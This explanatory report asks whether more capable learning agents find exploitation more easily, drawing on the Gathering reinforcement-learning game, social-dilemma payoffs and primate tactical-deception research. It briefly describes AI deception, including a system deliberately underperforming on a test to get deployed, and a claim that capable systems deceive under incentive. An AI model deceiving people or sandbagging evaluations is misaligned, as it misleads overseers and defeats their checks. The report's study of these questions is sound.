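# Does greater capability make exploitative social strategies easier for learning agents to find?

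## The question, its terms and the argument for yes

A learning agent is a system that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards or outcomes it experiences. People, many animals, and computer programs that learn by trial and error are all learning agents. When several learning agents share an environment, each may do well by cooperating with the others or by exploiting them. Primatologists studying monkeys and apes were the first to ask whether more capable agents find exploitation easier. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence now also study the question.

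*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a computer game called Gathering, which gives a simple case. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple is worth one point, and a new one appears in its place after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a set time. A hit earns no points, but while the rival is away, the agent that fired has all the apples to itself. An agent that starts out knowing none of this can learn to collect apples, and may then learn that knocking out the rival brings in more of them.

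### How the agents learn

An agent in Gathering has eight actions. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Reward is the number it receives after acting, which in Gathering is one for an apple and zero for anything else. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, observes the reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run.

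To improve, the agent must sometimes explore, which means trying something other than what currently looks best. The agents in Gathering explore crudely, by picking one of the eight actions at random with some probability and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated long-run reward. The probability of a random pick starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 during training.

"Long-run" is defined by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a future reward once for every step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9, it counts for less than one thirty-thousandth. An attack on a rival takes time now and yields apples later, so an agent with a low discount factor has little reason to learn it.

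In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's environment therefore includes other agents whose policies keep changing. A naive learner treats those other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues use naive learners. These agents don't reason about how the others learn, and that learning affects them only through a slow drift in the experience they collect.

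### Social dilemmas

The standard model of the conflict between cooperating and exploiting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives it these commonly used payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
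| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, but if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

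A social dilemma is the wider class of situations in which each agent is tempted or afraid to defect although all do better if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues define it by four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which in the table above would average 2.5 points a round.
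- T > R or P > S: players have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

The prisoner's dilemma gives players both motives to defect, greed and fear. Chicken, with payoffs such as T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, gives them only greed. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, gives them only fear. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, but a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate has reason to defect.

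A strategy is exploitative if it gains by making others worse off than they would be under mutual cooperation. The lone defector in the table gains two points over mutual cooperation, and the cooperator loses three.

In the table, defecting is a single move, as easy as cooperating, so greater capability doesn't make it easier to find. Outside such tables, both take skill. In a narrow corridor, for example, an agent may have to learn to stand aside to let a partner pass, or to position itself to block a rival. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, and call a game a sequential social dilemma when the long-run payoffs of its cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the four conditions. Either kind of policy may be harder to learn, and changing the payoffs in a table cannot represent that difference in difficulty.

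### Deception, coalition-breaking and elimination

Deception is behaviour that leads another agent to a false belief or a mistaken response, to the deceiver's advantage. This definition does not require intention, though many philosophical accounts do. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, also leave out intention when defining deception by artificial systems. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and so brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, do the same, defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

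Defining deception by its effect suits learning agents because reward can teach an agent to mislead others even if it has no notion of what they believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale from animal research that allows for this. Passive deception, such as camouflage, involves no choice. Conditioned deception persists because it has worked before. Complex or tactical deception includes a system underperforming on a test because it reasons that a poor result will get it deployed. Primatologists use "tactical deception" to mean a normal act in an unusual context that another individual misreads, to the actor's benefit, which is easier to observe than reasoning.

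Poker bluffs test the definition, because a player with a weak hand bets heavily and the opponent folds a better one. *The Moral Poker Face* classes bluffing as a type of deception but notes that poker players know it is part of the game. A good opponent may even have estimated the chance of a bluff correctly, and so hold no false belief. Folding was still a mistake given the cards, and it benefited the bluffer, so the bluff meets the definition. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, reaches a compatible formal result, that deception can occur in equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. A bluff also needs no motive beyond winning. Noam Brown, who led Facebook's work on a poker program, told the BBC that the program does not regard its bluffs as dishonest, only as the way to make the most money (reprinted in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither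 shaken nor stirred*). Facebook AI adds, in describing its program Pluribus, that a player who always bluffed would be too predictable and would probably lose heavily.

A bluff in poker, however, is not an exploitative strategy in the sense above. One player's winnings are another's losses, so there is no payoff from mutual cooperation for anyone to fall short of. Bluffing well shows that a program can mislead, but not that it would sacrifice a joint gain to do so.

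Coalition-breaking is leaving, betraying or splitting an alliance for private gain. This definition is awkward when a member walks out of an unfair alliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which pays both players more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. Suppose mutual defection pays 1, opting out pays 2 and mutual cooperation pays 3. Against a partner who defects, leaving pays 2, while staying pays 1 at best. Against a partner who cooperates, leaving pays less than cooperating. An agent that leaves only partners who defect is breaking a coalition for private gain, but it gains by ending its own exploitation. It differs from a traitor in how its policy treats a partner who cooperates.

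Alliances can also exploit outsiders. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI (2020)* gives the example of sellers who collude to fix prices. A seller who undercuts the cartel for profit betrays the other members but helps customers. Whether breaking a coalition is exploitative therefore depends on whose losses count.

Elimination is removing a rival from play, temporarily or permanently, to gain from its absence. The beam in Gathering is a clear example. Expelling a group member who takes from a common store without contributing also meets this definition, because the group gains from that member's absence. But a policy of expelling only cheats does not harm cooperators, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes punishment as often critical for sustaining cooperation. Punishment and exploitation rely on the same ability, since an agent that can shut out a cheat can also shut out an honest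 competitor. To tell them apart, an observer needs a record of what the expelled agent did beforehand as well as a count of expulsions.

### What "capable" can mean

Capability is what an agent is able to do. Studies of exploitation have measured it in at least six ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What a high value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Units in the agent's neural network | Whether training has put them to use |
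| Experience | How much play the agent has learned from | Whether that play included the situation at hand |
| Foresight | How far ahead rewards still matter, or how far the agent plans | Whether its forecasts are right |
| Memory | How much past play can affect the present choice | Whether the agent uses the record |
| Modelling of others | How well the agent predicts what others will do, believe or learn | What it does with the prediction |
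| General benchmark score | The share of a set of test questions it gets right | Which ability produced the score |

A single agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another. An agent with a very large network but a low discount factor will not value an advantage that arrives a hundred steps later. A tiny program with one bit of memory can follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then never again", which a larger program without memory cannot. Foresight may both encourage and discourage exploitation, because it lets an agent see the profit in a betrayal and also the retaliation that would follow. An agent that models how others learn can attempt opponent shaping, which means choosing its own behaviour to influence what another agent learns. It may steer that agent towards cooperation or towards submission.

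Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw a related line between a score, which depends on the mix of questions in a benchmark, and a capability, an underlying property that predicts success across tasks. In the standard model they start from, the probability of success on a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success rises as capability overtakes difficulty. When θ equals b, the agent succeeds half the time.

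Which agents become more capable also matters. An experiment can give a larger network to one agent, to test the effect of an advantage over others, or to every agent, to test the effect of a higher general level. An exploit that works in the first experiment may fail in the second.

### What it takes to find a strategy

"Finding" a strategy covers four stages. First, the agent must be able to represent the strategy, which in Gathering means its network can encode a rule linking the rival's position to turning and firing. Second, it must come upon the strategy while exploring. Third, it must carry the strategy out well, since a beam that misses wastes time. Fourth, it must keep using the strategy, which requires that the extra apples outweigh what the agent loses by attacking and that nothing else discourages the attack. Greater capability could help at one stage but not at another. For example,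 a larger network widens what the agent can represent but does not by itself lead it to try the right actions.

Arithmetic is most useful at the stage where an agent comes upon a strategy. Suppose a tactic needs six particular actions in a row, and the agent has eight actions to choose from at each step. An agent that acts at random gets all six right with probability (1/8)^6, or once in 262,144 tries. An agent that picks the right action half the time at each step succeeds with probability (1/2)^6, or once in 64. Making the right action four times as likely at each step makes the whole tactic 4,096 times as likely.

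Textbooks call this problem the combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making (2023)*, the learner faces a row of states with two actions at each, and the chance of finding the full correct sequence at random shrinks exponentially with its length. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States (2026)* uses a similar lock as a teaching example for further training language models. *PC-PG (2020)* describes a harder lock, in which nine out of ten actions lead to a dead end and every correct step brings a small penalty until the large reward at the end. An attack in Gathering is somewhat similar, because an agent lining up a rival loses time it could use to collect apples.

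Real tactics are usually easier to find than a lock's combination, because several sequences may work and an agent may have learned parts of one for other purposes. If it already performs four of the six actions reliably, only two are left to chance, and the odds are again one in 64.

The same arithmetic applies to cooperation. Two hunters who must meet before they strike also need a long sequence of correct actions, and the same improvement helps them by the same factor. Greater capability helps the longer strategy more. Suppose peaceful collecting takes three particular actions and an attack takes six. An agent that acts at random finds the attack 512 times less often than the peaceful routine, while an agent that is right half the time finds it only 8 times less often. If cooperation takes six steps and exploitation three, the improvement helps cooperation more instead.

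### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting more capable agents to exploit more can now take a definite form:

1. Exploitation is harder to learn than the cooperative alternative.
2. Greater capability lowers that difficulty.
3. The exploitative strategy still pays when the others are capable too.
4. Nothing in the agent's training or values stops its use.

If greater capability makes exploitation less difficult, exploitation becomes easier to find, so the answer to the question in its narrowest sense is yes. But cooperation becomes easier to find as well. The argument that capability favors exploitation over cooperation depends on the claim that exploitation is harder. In the model above, with a = 1, an agent succeeds about 5% of the time at an attack three units above its capability and about 95% of the time at a peaceful strategy three units below it. If its capability rises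 by three units, it succeeds at the attack half the time, while its success rate at the peaceful strategy can rise by only about five percentage points. Where cooperation is the harder strategy, weak agents already exploit one another, and greater capability favors cooperation instead.

Greater capability makes a task easier almost by definition, provided the measure of capability matches the task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* gives the example of an automated assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A person could always have done this by telephone, but hardly anyone would take the trouble. However, the same abilities can serve both cooperation and exploitation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that understanding others helps an agent find their weaknesses as well as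 their needs, and that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood (2025)* makes the same point about theory of mind, the ability to model what others believe and want.

Researchers disagree about whether exploitation still works among capable agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that shared gains in coercive skill tend to cancel, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about as evenly matched as before, while gains in cooperative skill add up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is less optimistic. It expects coordination failures between agents with the same goal to ease as general capabilities improve, but warns that conflict between agents with different goals may get worse, because the goals themselves cause it. The chess comparison seems sound for contests over a fixed prize, but it is weaker for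 social dilemmas, where evenly matched agents can cancel each other's advantage and still end up with 1 point each instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating. It also assumes that defence improves as fast as attack.

The premise about training and values concerns propensity, which is how often an agent uses a strategy that it is able to use. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. Their battery has separate scales for cooperativeness and competitiveness, and an agent can be high on both, as players in team games often are. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with excellent communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate, not because it lacks ability.

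Chen and colleagues argue for yes more strongly than most. They hold that systems with enough capability and enough incentive inevitably deceive once outside conditions prompt them to, and that the risk grows with capability. But their claim doesn't cover a capable system with no incentive to deceive, so whether capable systems will inevitably deceive depends on how often training supplies that incentive.

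## Brain size and deception across primate species

The longest-running debate about capability and deception concerns monkeys and apes. Tests that compare intelligence across species have not worked well, so researchers use the size of the brain, or of one part of it, as a stand-in for what a species can learn and remember. They then ask whether members of larger-brained species deceive one another more often.

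### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Before the 1980s, most scientists assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with the physical world, by helping animals find food, remember safe places and notice danger. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes how a few researchers came to a different view. Alison Jolly studied lemurs, which are highly social but seemed inept with objects, and in 1966 she suggested that general intelligence might be a result of complex social living and not its cause. Nicholas Humphrey knew that captive monkeys handled experimenters' gadgets well, but he saw nothing nearly as hard in their natural surroundings. In 1976 he proposed that their difficult problems came from living with one another. In 1982 Frans de Waal used quotations from Niccolò Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose allies, and in 1988 Richard Byrne and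 Andrew Whiten named the idea in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that the demands of living in a group were a major cause of the evolution of intelligence. It covers cooperation as well as treachery. Old World monkeys (the African and Asian group that includes baboons and macaques) groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights, and they reconcile with important friends after quarrels. Byrne counts this behavior as Machiavellian too, because it ultimately benefits the animal or its kin.

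The hypothesis is that social life led to larger brains over many generations. Whether capability makes exploitation easier to find depends on the opposite effect, that of an animal's brain on its tactics. Both effects lead to the same prediction, because if large brains evolved because they help in social life, larger-brained species should show more social skill. One such skill is deception, which observers have noted across the whole primate order.

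### How the records were collected

Individual observers rarely see deception, because companions who know an animal soon learn to ignore it if it keeps giving false alarms. Field workers therefore each had only a few anecdotes and hesitated to publish them. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, pooled these anecdotes by sending a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, asking for behavior that fitted their definition of tactical deception. They accepted all 75 records that came back, including doubtful ones, and added a few published cases. They then sorted the records into thirteen types, such as hiding something from view, leading a rival away from food, and diverting an attacker onto a third animal.

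In one recorded case, a young baboon approached an adult female who was feeding. She made no threat, but he screamed as if she had attacked him. The group's adult male ran up, the female retreated, and the young baboon took over the food. The same thing happened twice more within about seven minutes.

Another record describes coalition-breaking in a troop of yellow baboons, where middle- and low-ranking males often joined forces to challenge a high-ranking male for the female he was guarding. The eighth-ranking of the thirteen males would join such a coalition but stay in the background, wait until the guarding male was chasing the ally who had started the challenge, and run off with the female. He spent more days with potentially fertile females than any male except the top-ranking one. The observer thought the baboon might simply have learned from experience that this worked.

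Many of the other records don't describe exploitation as this report defines it. A low-ranking chimpanzee who hides his courtship from a dominant male is avoiding a beating, and a baboon who turns her back to hide good food is keeping what she found. Neither is cheating a cooperative partner. A count of tactical deceptions therefore includes some self-defence by weaker animals as well as exploitation.

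By 1992 the catalogue had grown large enough to compare groups of species. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records of deception. Strepsirhines, the branch that includes lemurs and bush babies, had none.

### Byrne and Corp's comparison of 18 species

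Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used the catalogue to test the hypothesis. From the records of free-ranging animals up to 1990, they included every case that the original observer judged to fit the definition. *Machiavellian Monkeys* (Zimmer, 2004) reports that their 18 species came from all the major branches of the primates.

Raw counts would have been misleading, because a species that fifty people watch will produce more anecdotes than an equally deceptive species that five people watch. For the 1988 survey, Whiten and Byrne sent questionnaires to 59 people who studied the family of monkeys that includes baboons and macaques, but to only seven who studied lemurs and their relatives. The baboon and macaque family supplied examples of all thirteen types of deception. Byrne and Corp therefore controlled statistically for observer effort and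 compared rates of deception.

The researchers measured capability by the volume of the neocortex. This outer part of the mammalian brain is important for perception, movement and higher cognition. In humans, it makes up more than 80% of the brain's mass, according to New Scientist's *Sneakiest primates have biggest brains* (2004).

Neocortex volume predicted the rate of deception well after controlling for observer effort. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. Bush babies and lemurs were among the least deceptive species, while macaques and the great apes were among the most.

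Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect, which helps to rule out two simpler explanations. Larger animals tend to have a larger neocortex, but the rest of their brain is larger too, so if body size alone explained deception, both should have predicted it. Similarly, if deception depended only on having more companions to deceive, group size should have predicted it. Neither argument is conclusive, because a sample of 18 species can easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

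Byrne attributes the link to fast learning. In *Monkeying around* (2004), a University of St Andrews press release on the study, he said that successful deception depends on learning quickly about many individuals, their kinship and their past dealings. In his 2018 retrospective, he argued that most records of deception can be explained as learning from natural coincidences. For example, a young baboon screams for an unrelated reason, its mother drives an adult away from food, and the youngster gets the food. An animal that already knows who will defend whom and learns from very few examples can turn this accident into a tactic.

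On this account, a larger neocortex makes deception easier to find, in the sense that it helps an animal turn a chance discovery into a habit. If a lucky accident of this kind happens five times in an animal's youth, a species that needs three examples will learn the trick, but one that needs thirty will not. But the same gain in learning speed would help an animal learn which companions return favors. Byrne told New Scientist that he was sure a measure of cooperative skill would have given a similar result. The 18-species comparison therefore supports the claim that capability makes deception easier, but not the claim that it favors deception over cooperation.

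### Objections to the records

Several critics replied to Whiten and Byrne in commentaries printed with the 1988 paper. The psychologist Irwin Bernstein objected that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'." He compared their questionnaire to one asking people for dreams that were followed by an accident to the person dreamed about. Such a survey would bring in many replies, but it would not show how often people had the same dream and no accident followed.

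Whiten and Byrne had raised the same problem. One of their records describes a gorilla who built six nests in 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant she wanted to reach. She may usually have built that many, and an observer would need a record of her nest-building on ordinary days to know. They proposed calculating how likely the act was to occur at that moment by chance, which would require observers to record honest behavior as carefully as deceptive behavior. They also accepted that no single anecdote was conclusive. Repeated reports gave them confidence, especially when independent observers described the same tactic. One contributor had watched Japanese macaques divert attackers onto a third animal more than 50 times in 27 years.

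A bias that grows with brain size could create a correlation between brain size and deception, whereas random errors would only weaken one. Observers' expectations may be such a bias. Whiten and Byrne asked whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists "who are keen to find 'cleverness'". A contributor who had seen no deception in lemurs believed that ring-tailed lemurs lacked the intelligence for it. Gordon Burghardt, another commentator, reviewed objections to animal anecdotes that the psychologist Margaret Washburn had listed in 1908. He thought the contributors' training addressed some of them, but not the concerns about the observer's affection for the animal or the human wish to tell a good story.

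Byrne and Corp's correction for observer effort does not remove this bias, because it adjusts for how much people studied a species, not for how readily they interpreted its behavior as deceptive. McNally and Jackson, whose study is described below, defend trusting the original observers because they were best placed to judge what they saw. That is reasonable for a single case, but it doesn't help if people who watch apes and people who watch lemurs judge by different standards.

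Analyses that treat every species as an independent case also overstate their evidence, because related species share ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, both inherited a large neocortex from a common ancestor. If they also both deceive often, one evolutionary event may appear in the data twice. Lefebvre (2012), in *Primate encephalization*, notes that many early studies of brain size ignored this problem. His review includes only analyses that correct for it, and Byrne and Corp's is among them, so the objection applies less to their result than to the earlier comparisons.

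### A model of deception among cooperators

Even perfect records would not explain why some species deceive more than others. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) propose an explanation based on opportunity rather than brain size. When animals cooperate only with those that cooperate in return, cheating openly gains an animal little, so it can benefit from hiding its cheating.

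Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a very large population. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b. Each individual follows one of three fixed strategies:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators.
- Honest defectors never cooperate and do nothing to hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never cooperate either, but pay a cost d to conceal it.

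Conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate with an honest defector in a proportion s of their encounters. They fail to recognize a deceiver, and so cooperate with it, with probability q. When they do recognize a deceiver, they still cooperate by mistake with probability s. A deceiver therefore receives cooperation with probability q + (1 − q)s, which equals q + s − qs.

Suppose nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator. A cooperator then earns b − c per round, an honest defector earns bs, and a deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d. Deceivers can invade, meaning that a few of them will do better than the cooperators around them and so become more common, if

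b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

With McNally and Jackson's values of b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the payoffs are as follows:

| Strategy, when nearly all others cooperate conditionally | Concealment works 80% of the time (q = 0.8) | Concealment works 50% of the time (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tactical deceiver | 1.26 − d | 0.90 − d |
| Honest defector | 0.30 | 0.30 |

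At q = 0.8, deceivers invade if deceiving lowers their payoff by less than 0.26. At q = 0.5, they cannot invade even if deceiving doesn't lower it at all. Honest defectors cannot invade in either case. A small improvement in concealment can thus determine whether a strategy fails or takes over.

Deceivers do not last after they take over, however. Once everyone is a deceiver, nobody cooperates, and each deceiver loses d without gaining anything. An honest defector avoids that loss and earns 0, so honest defectors spread, leaving a population without cooperation. If q stays constant, deceivers always disappear eventually, sometimes after destroying the cooperation they depended on.

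Deceivers can persist only if deception works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson think this likely, because cooperators who often meet deceivers get practice at spotting them. They set q equal to 1 minus the deceivers' share of the population, so a rare deceiver goes unnoticed and can invade whenever deceiving costs less than cooperating. A rare cooperator can invade a population of deceivers if the cost of deceiving, d, is greater than cs, which is 0.1 here. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its payoffs give this direction.) When both can invade, the two strategies can coexist. If deceiving costs 0.3, the payoffs balance when about 19% of the population are deceivers. If the cost falls to 0.15, that share rises to about 40%.

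In this model, greater capability could make exploitation more or less beneficial, depending on which skill improves and in which agents. Better deceivers have a higher q or a lower d, and both favor deception. Better detectors of deception lower q, which works against it. But cooperators who get better only at recognizing open cheats lower s, and McNally and Jackson found that a lower s widens the range of conditions in which deceivers and cooperators coexist. Concealment is more worthwhile when open cheating brings less benefit.

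The strategies in the model are fixed, and natural selection changes only how common each one is. No individual learns, so the model shows when selection would favor deception but not how an animal would discover it.

### Cooperation and deception in 24 species

McNally and Jackson predicted from the model that species with more forms of cooperation would deceive more, since each form gives deceivers another opportunity. They tested this on 24 species: 3 prosimians (lemurs and their relatives), 7 New World monkeys, 10 Old World monkeys and 4 apes. They started from the 1990 catalogue and added later published cases. They scored each species' cooperativeness from 0 to 3, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young.

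Their regression predicted the logarithm of one plus the deception rate from the cooperativeness score, the neocortex ratio, and research effort together. The neocortex ratio is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Research effort was the number of papers published on the species between 1982 and 2012. The regression also accounted for shared ancestry by treating closely related species as partly repeated observations.

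| Data | Effect of cooperativeness (β) | Effect of neocortex ratio (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | 0.96 (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010) | 0.83 (standard error 0.63, p = 0.20) |
| Captive animals included | 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005) | −0.039 (standard error 0.43, p = 0.93) |

If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 0.96 means that each additional cooperative behavior multiplies (deception rate + 1) by about 2.6. The results were similar when neocortex volume, Byrne and Corp's measure, replaced the neocortex ratio. Cooperativeness still predicted deception in free-ranging animals (p = 0.013), and neocortex volume did not (p = 0.64).

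The data don't rule out an effect of brain size on deception. For free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of the neocortex ratio is positive, but its standard error is so large that the true effect could be zero or substantial. With 24 species and three predictors, the regression has little power to distinguish between these possibilities. Including captive animals moves the estimate to about zero, which weakens the case for the brain-size account, though captivity also changes how animals behave and how closely people watch them.

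Controlling for cooperation may also hide part of the neocortex's effect on deception. If a larger neocortex helps a species form coalitions, and coalitions create openings for deceit, then brain size increases deception through coalitions. A regression that holds the number of cooperative behaviors fixed will attribute that effect to cooperation. McNally and Jackson's result could therefore arise either because cooperation matters instead of brain size or because brain size works through cooperation.

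The cooperativeness score is also crude. It counts a behavior as present or absent, so a species that forms coalitions every day scores the same as one that does so only occasionally. Well-studied species are more likely to have both cooperative behaviors and deception on record, which could produce a correlation even if cooperativeness and deception are unrelated. The control for research effort should reduce this problem but may not remove it. McNally and Jackson acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call their analysis initial support for the hypothesis, not an authoritative test. They also report qualitatively the same results using only the 1990 catalogue.

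### Diet or social life

A separate dispute concerns why primate brains grew large. Deaner and colleagues (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, describe early studies, some of which linked larger brains to eating fruit and ranging widely, and others to living in larger groups and deceiving more often. The fruit hypothesis rests on the idea that fruit is harder to keep track of than leaves because it is scattered and ripens at different times.

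In 2017, DeCasien and colleagues and Powell and colleagues both found that primate brain size was linked more strongly and consistently to ecological factors, such as diet, than to social factors. *Why big brains?* (2021) largely supports this finding. Diet appeared in every best-fitting model for primates, though there was also some support for a link between whole-brain volume and two measures of sociality. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues used a method that estimates the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together, and concluded that both diet and sociality influenced brain size.

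Much of the disagreement depends on how researchers measure brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. They found that social life, cooperation and cognition were consistently linked to absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet was linked to relative brain size, meaning brain size compared with what body size would predict.

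Byrne argues that absolute size is the right measure of intellectual power, because a computer's capacity depends on how many components it has. If two species both have brains 50% larger than their bodies predict, their relative brain sizes are identical, but if the predicted sizes are 20 grams and 200 grams, one has 10 extra grams of brain and the other has 100. In Byrne's view, relative size shows how heavily the brain draws on the animal's energy supply, and a diet of fruit may matter mainly because it provides the energy a large brain needs. Lefebvre gives some support to the argument about components, since the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain mass in primates, though not in rodents.

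This reply is plausible, but it also shows how freely researchers can choose a measure of brain enlargement. Lefebvre counted 26 different measures in the 26 studies he reviewed, and many studies tried several. With so many available, some measure is likely to fit each hypothesis.

Byrne no longer defends the hypothesis as a complete explanation. Great apes do not live in larger groups than monkeys, and their technical skill in getting and preparing food is what distinguishes them. He maintains only that nobody has shown the challenge of social life to be irrelevant.

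This dispute has limited bearing on deception because it concerns why large brains evolved, not how animals use them now. A neocortex that grew because it helped ancestors find fruit could still help their descendants learn to deceive. If diet were the whole cause, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis would be wrong, but Byrne and Corp's correlation would still need an explanation.

Evidence that brain size is a poor guide to ability threatens that correlation more directly. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that the two groups performed comparably, although apes have larger brains relative to their bodies. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs of six species and found that those from species with larger groups did better on social tasks but not on nonsocial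 ones. They describe the relationship between brain size and cognition as equivocal. If social skill can vary with a species' way of life like this, a larger brain isn't the only way to gain it.

### From species to individual learners

Whiten and Byrne listed three reasons why one species might have more recorded deception than another: people watched it more or better, its way of life gave it more to gain from deception, or it was more intelligent. These reasons are hard to separate in their own comparison of apes, where they had records of nine types of deception in chimpanzees and two in gorillas. Chimpanzees may be more intelligent, but they also live in a more fluid society, while gorillas live in small, stable family groups where an animal has few chances to deceive and little to gain from it. The chimpanzee records also came from captive animals or animals that people fed, which made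 close and continuous observation possible.

Greater capability across a whole species may make some deceptions rarer, because it makes animals better at detecting deception as well as at deceiving. The chimpanzee records included none of the four types of deception that involve misleading one animal about another, although the monkey records included all four. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzees might be too socially intelligent to fall for them.

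A correlation across species compares averages, so it could hold even if the quickest learners within every species deceived no more than the slowest. Observers report tactical deception only in certain individuals, and its exact form varies within a species, which Byrne takes as evidence that animals learn it rather than inherit it. Differences between individuals are therefore the most relevant evidence, but the catalogue was not designed to measure them. Social complexity could also increase both capability and deception, if living with many companions itself improves learning. Byrne cites a 2018 study of Australian magpies by Ashton and colleagues, in which birds from larger groups performed better on learning tests.

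At best, the primate evidence could show that species able to learn faster in social settings also tend to deceive more, after accounting for observers' attention, shared ancestry and opportunity. It could not show that a given animal would have learned more tricks if it had a larger neocortex but lived in the same group and competed for the same food, because that would require changing a learner's capacity while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can do this with artificial agents but not with primates.

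## What manipulation requires of a mind: animals, children and adults

Comparisons across species show which animals deceive most often, but not what an individual has to understand to deceive. The young baboon that screamed to get an adult female's food may have foreseen what the adult male would believe, or may have learned only that screaming brings food. If learning from reward is enough, many animals could discover such tricks, and understanding other minds better might not help much.

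### Levels of deception

The psychologist Robert Mitchell sorted deception into four levels by what produces it. *Catch me if you can* (d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first three with a flower, a mouse and a gull.

| Level | What produces the behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed trait, always on display | Spots on a beetle daisy resemble female flies, and the males they attract pollinate it |
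| 2 | An inborn response to a particular stimulus | A mouse freezes when it smells a predator |
| 3 | Learning from reward | A gull taps the ground with its feet, and worms surface as if a mole were coming |
| 4 | An intention to mislead | A child names the wrong cup so that a searcher will look there |

Byrne counts levels 3 and 4 as tactical deception. The gull taps voluntarily and fools the worms, but it only needs to have associated tapping with food. Level 4 requires a theory of mind, because the actor must intend another individual to hold a false belief. Psychologists usually test for a theory of mind with a false-belief task, in which a child must predict that a character will look for an object where she last saw it, although the child knows it has moved. Most children pass at age four or five.

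*Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) uses a different scale, which covers only tactical deception. At level 1, the animal may simply have learned the tactic from reward. At level 1.5, it also understands what others can see. A monkey might hide behind a rock, for example, because a rival cannot see it there. At level 2, the animal tries to change what others know. The monkey would also take a detour to the rock while the rival was watching, to conceal that it meant to hide.

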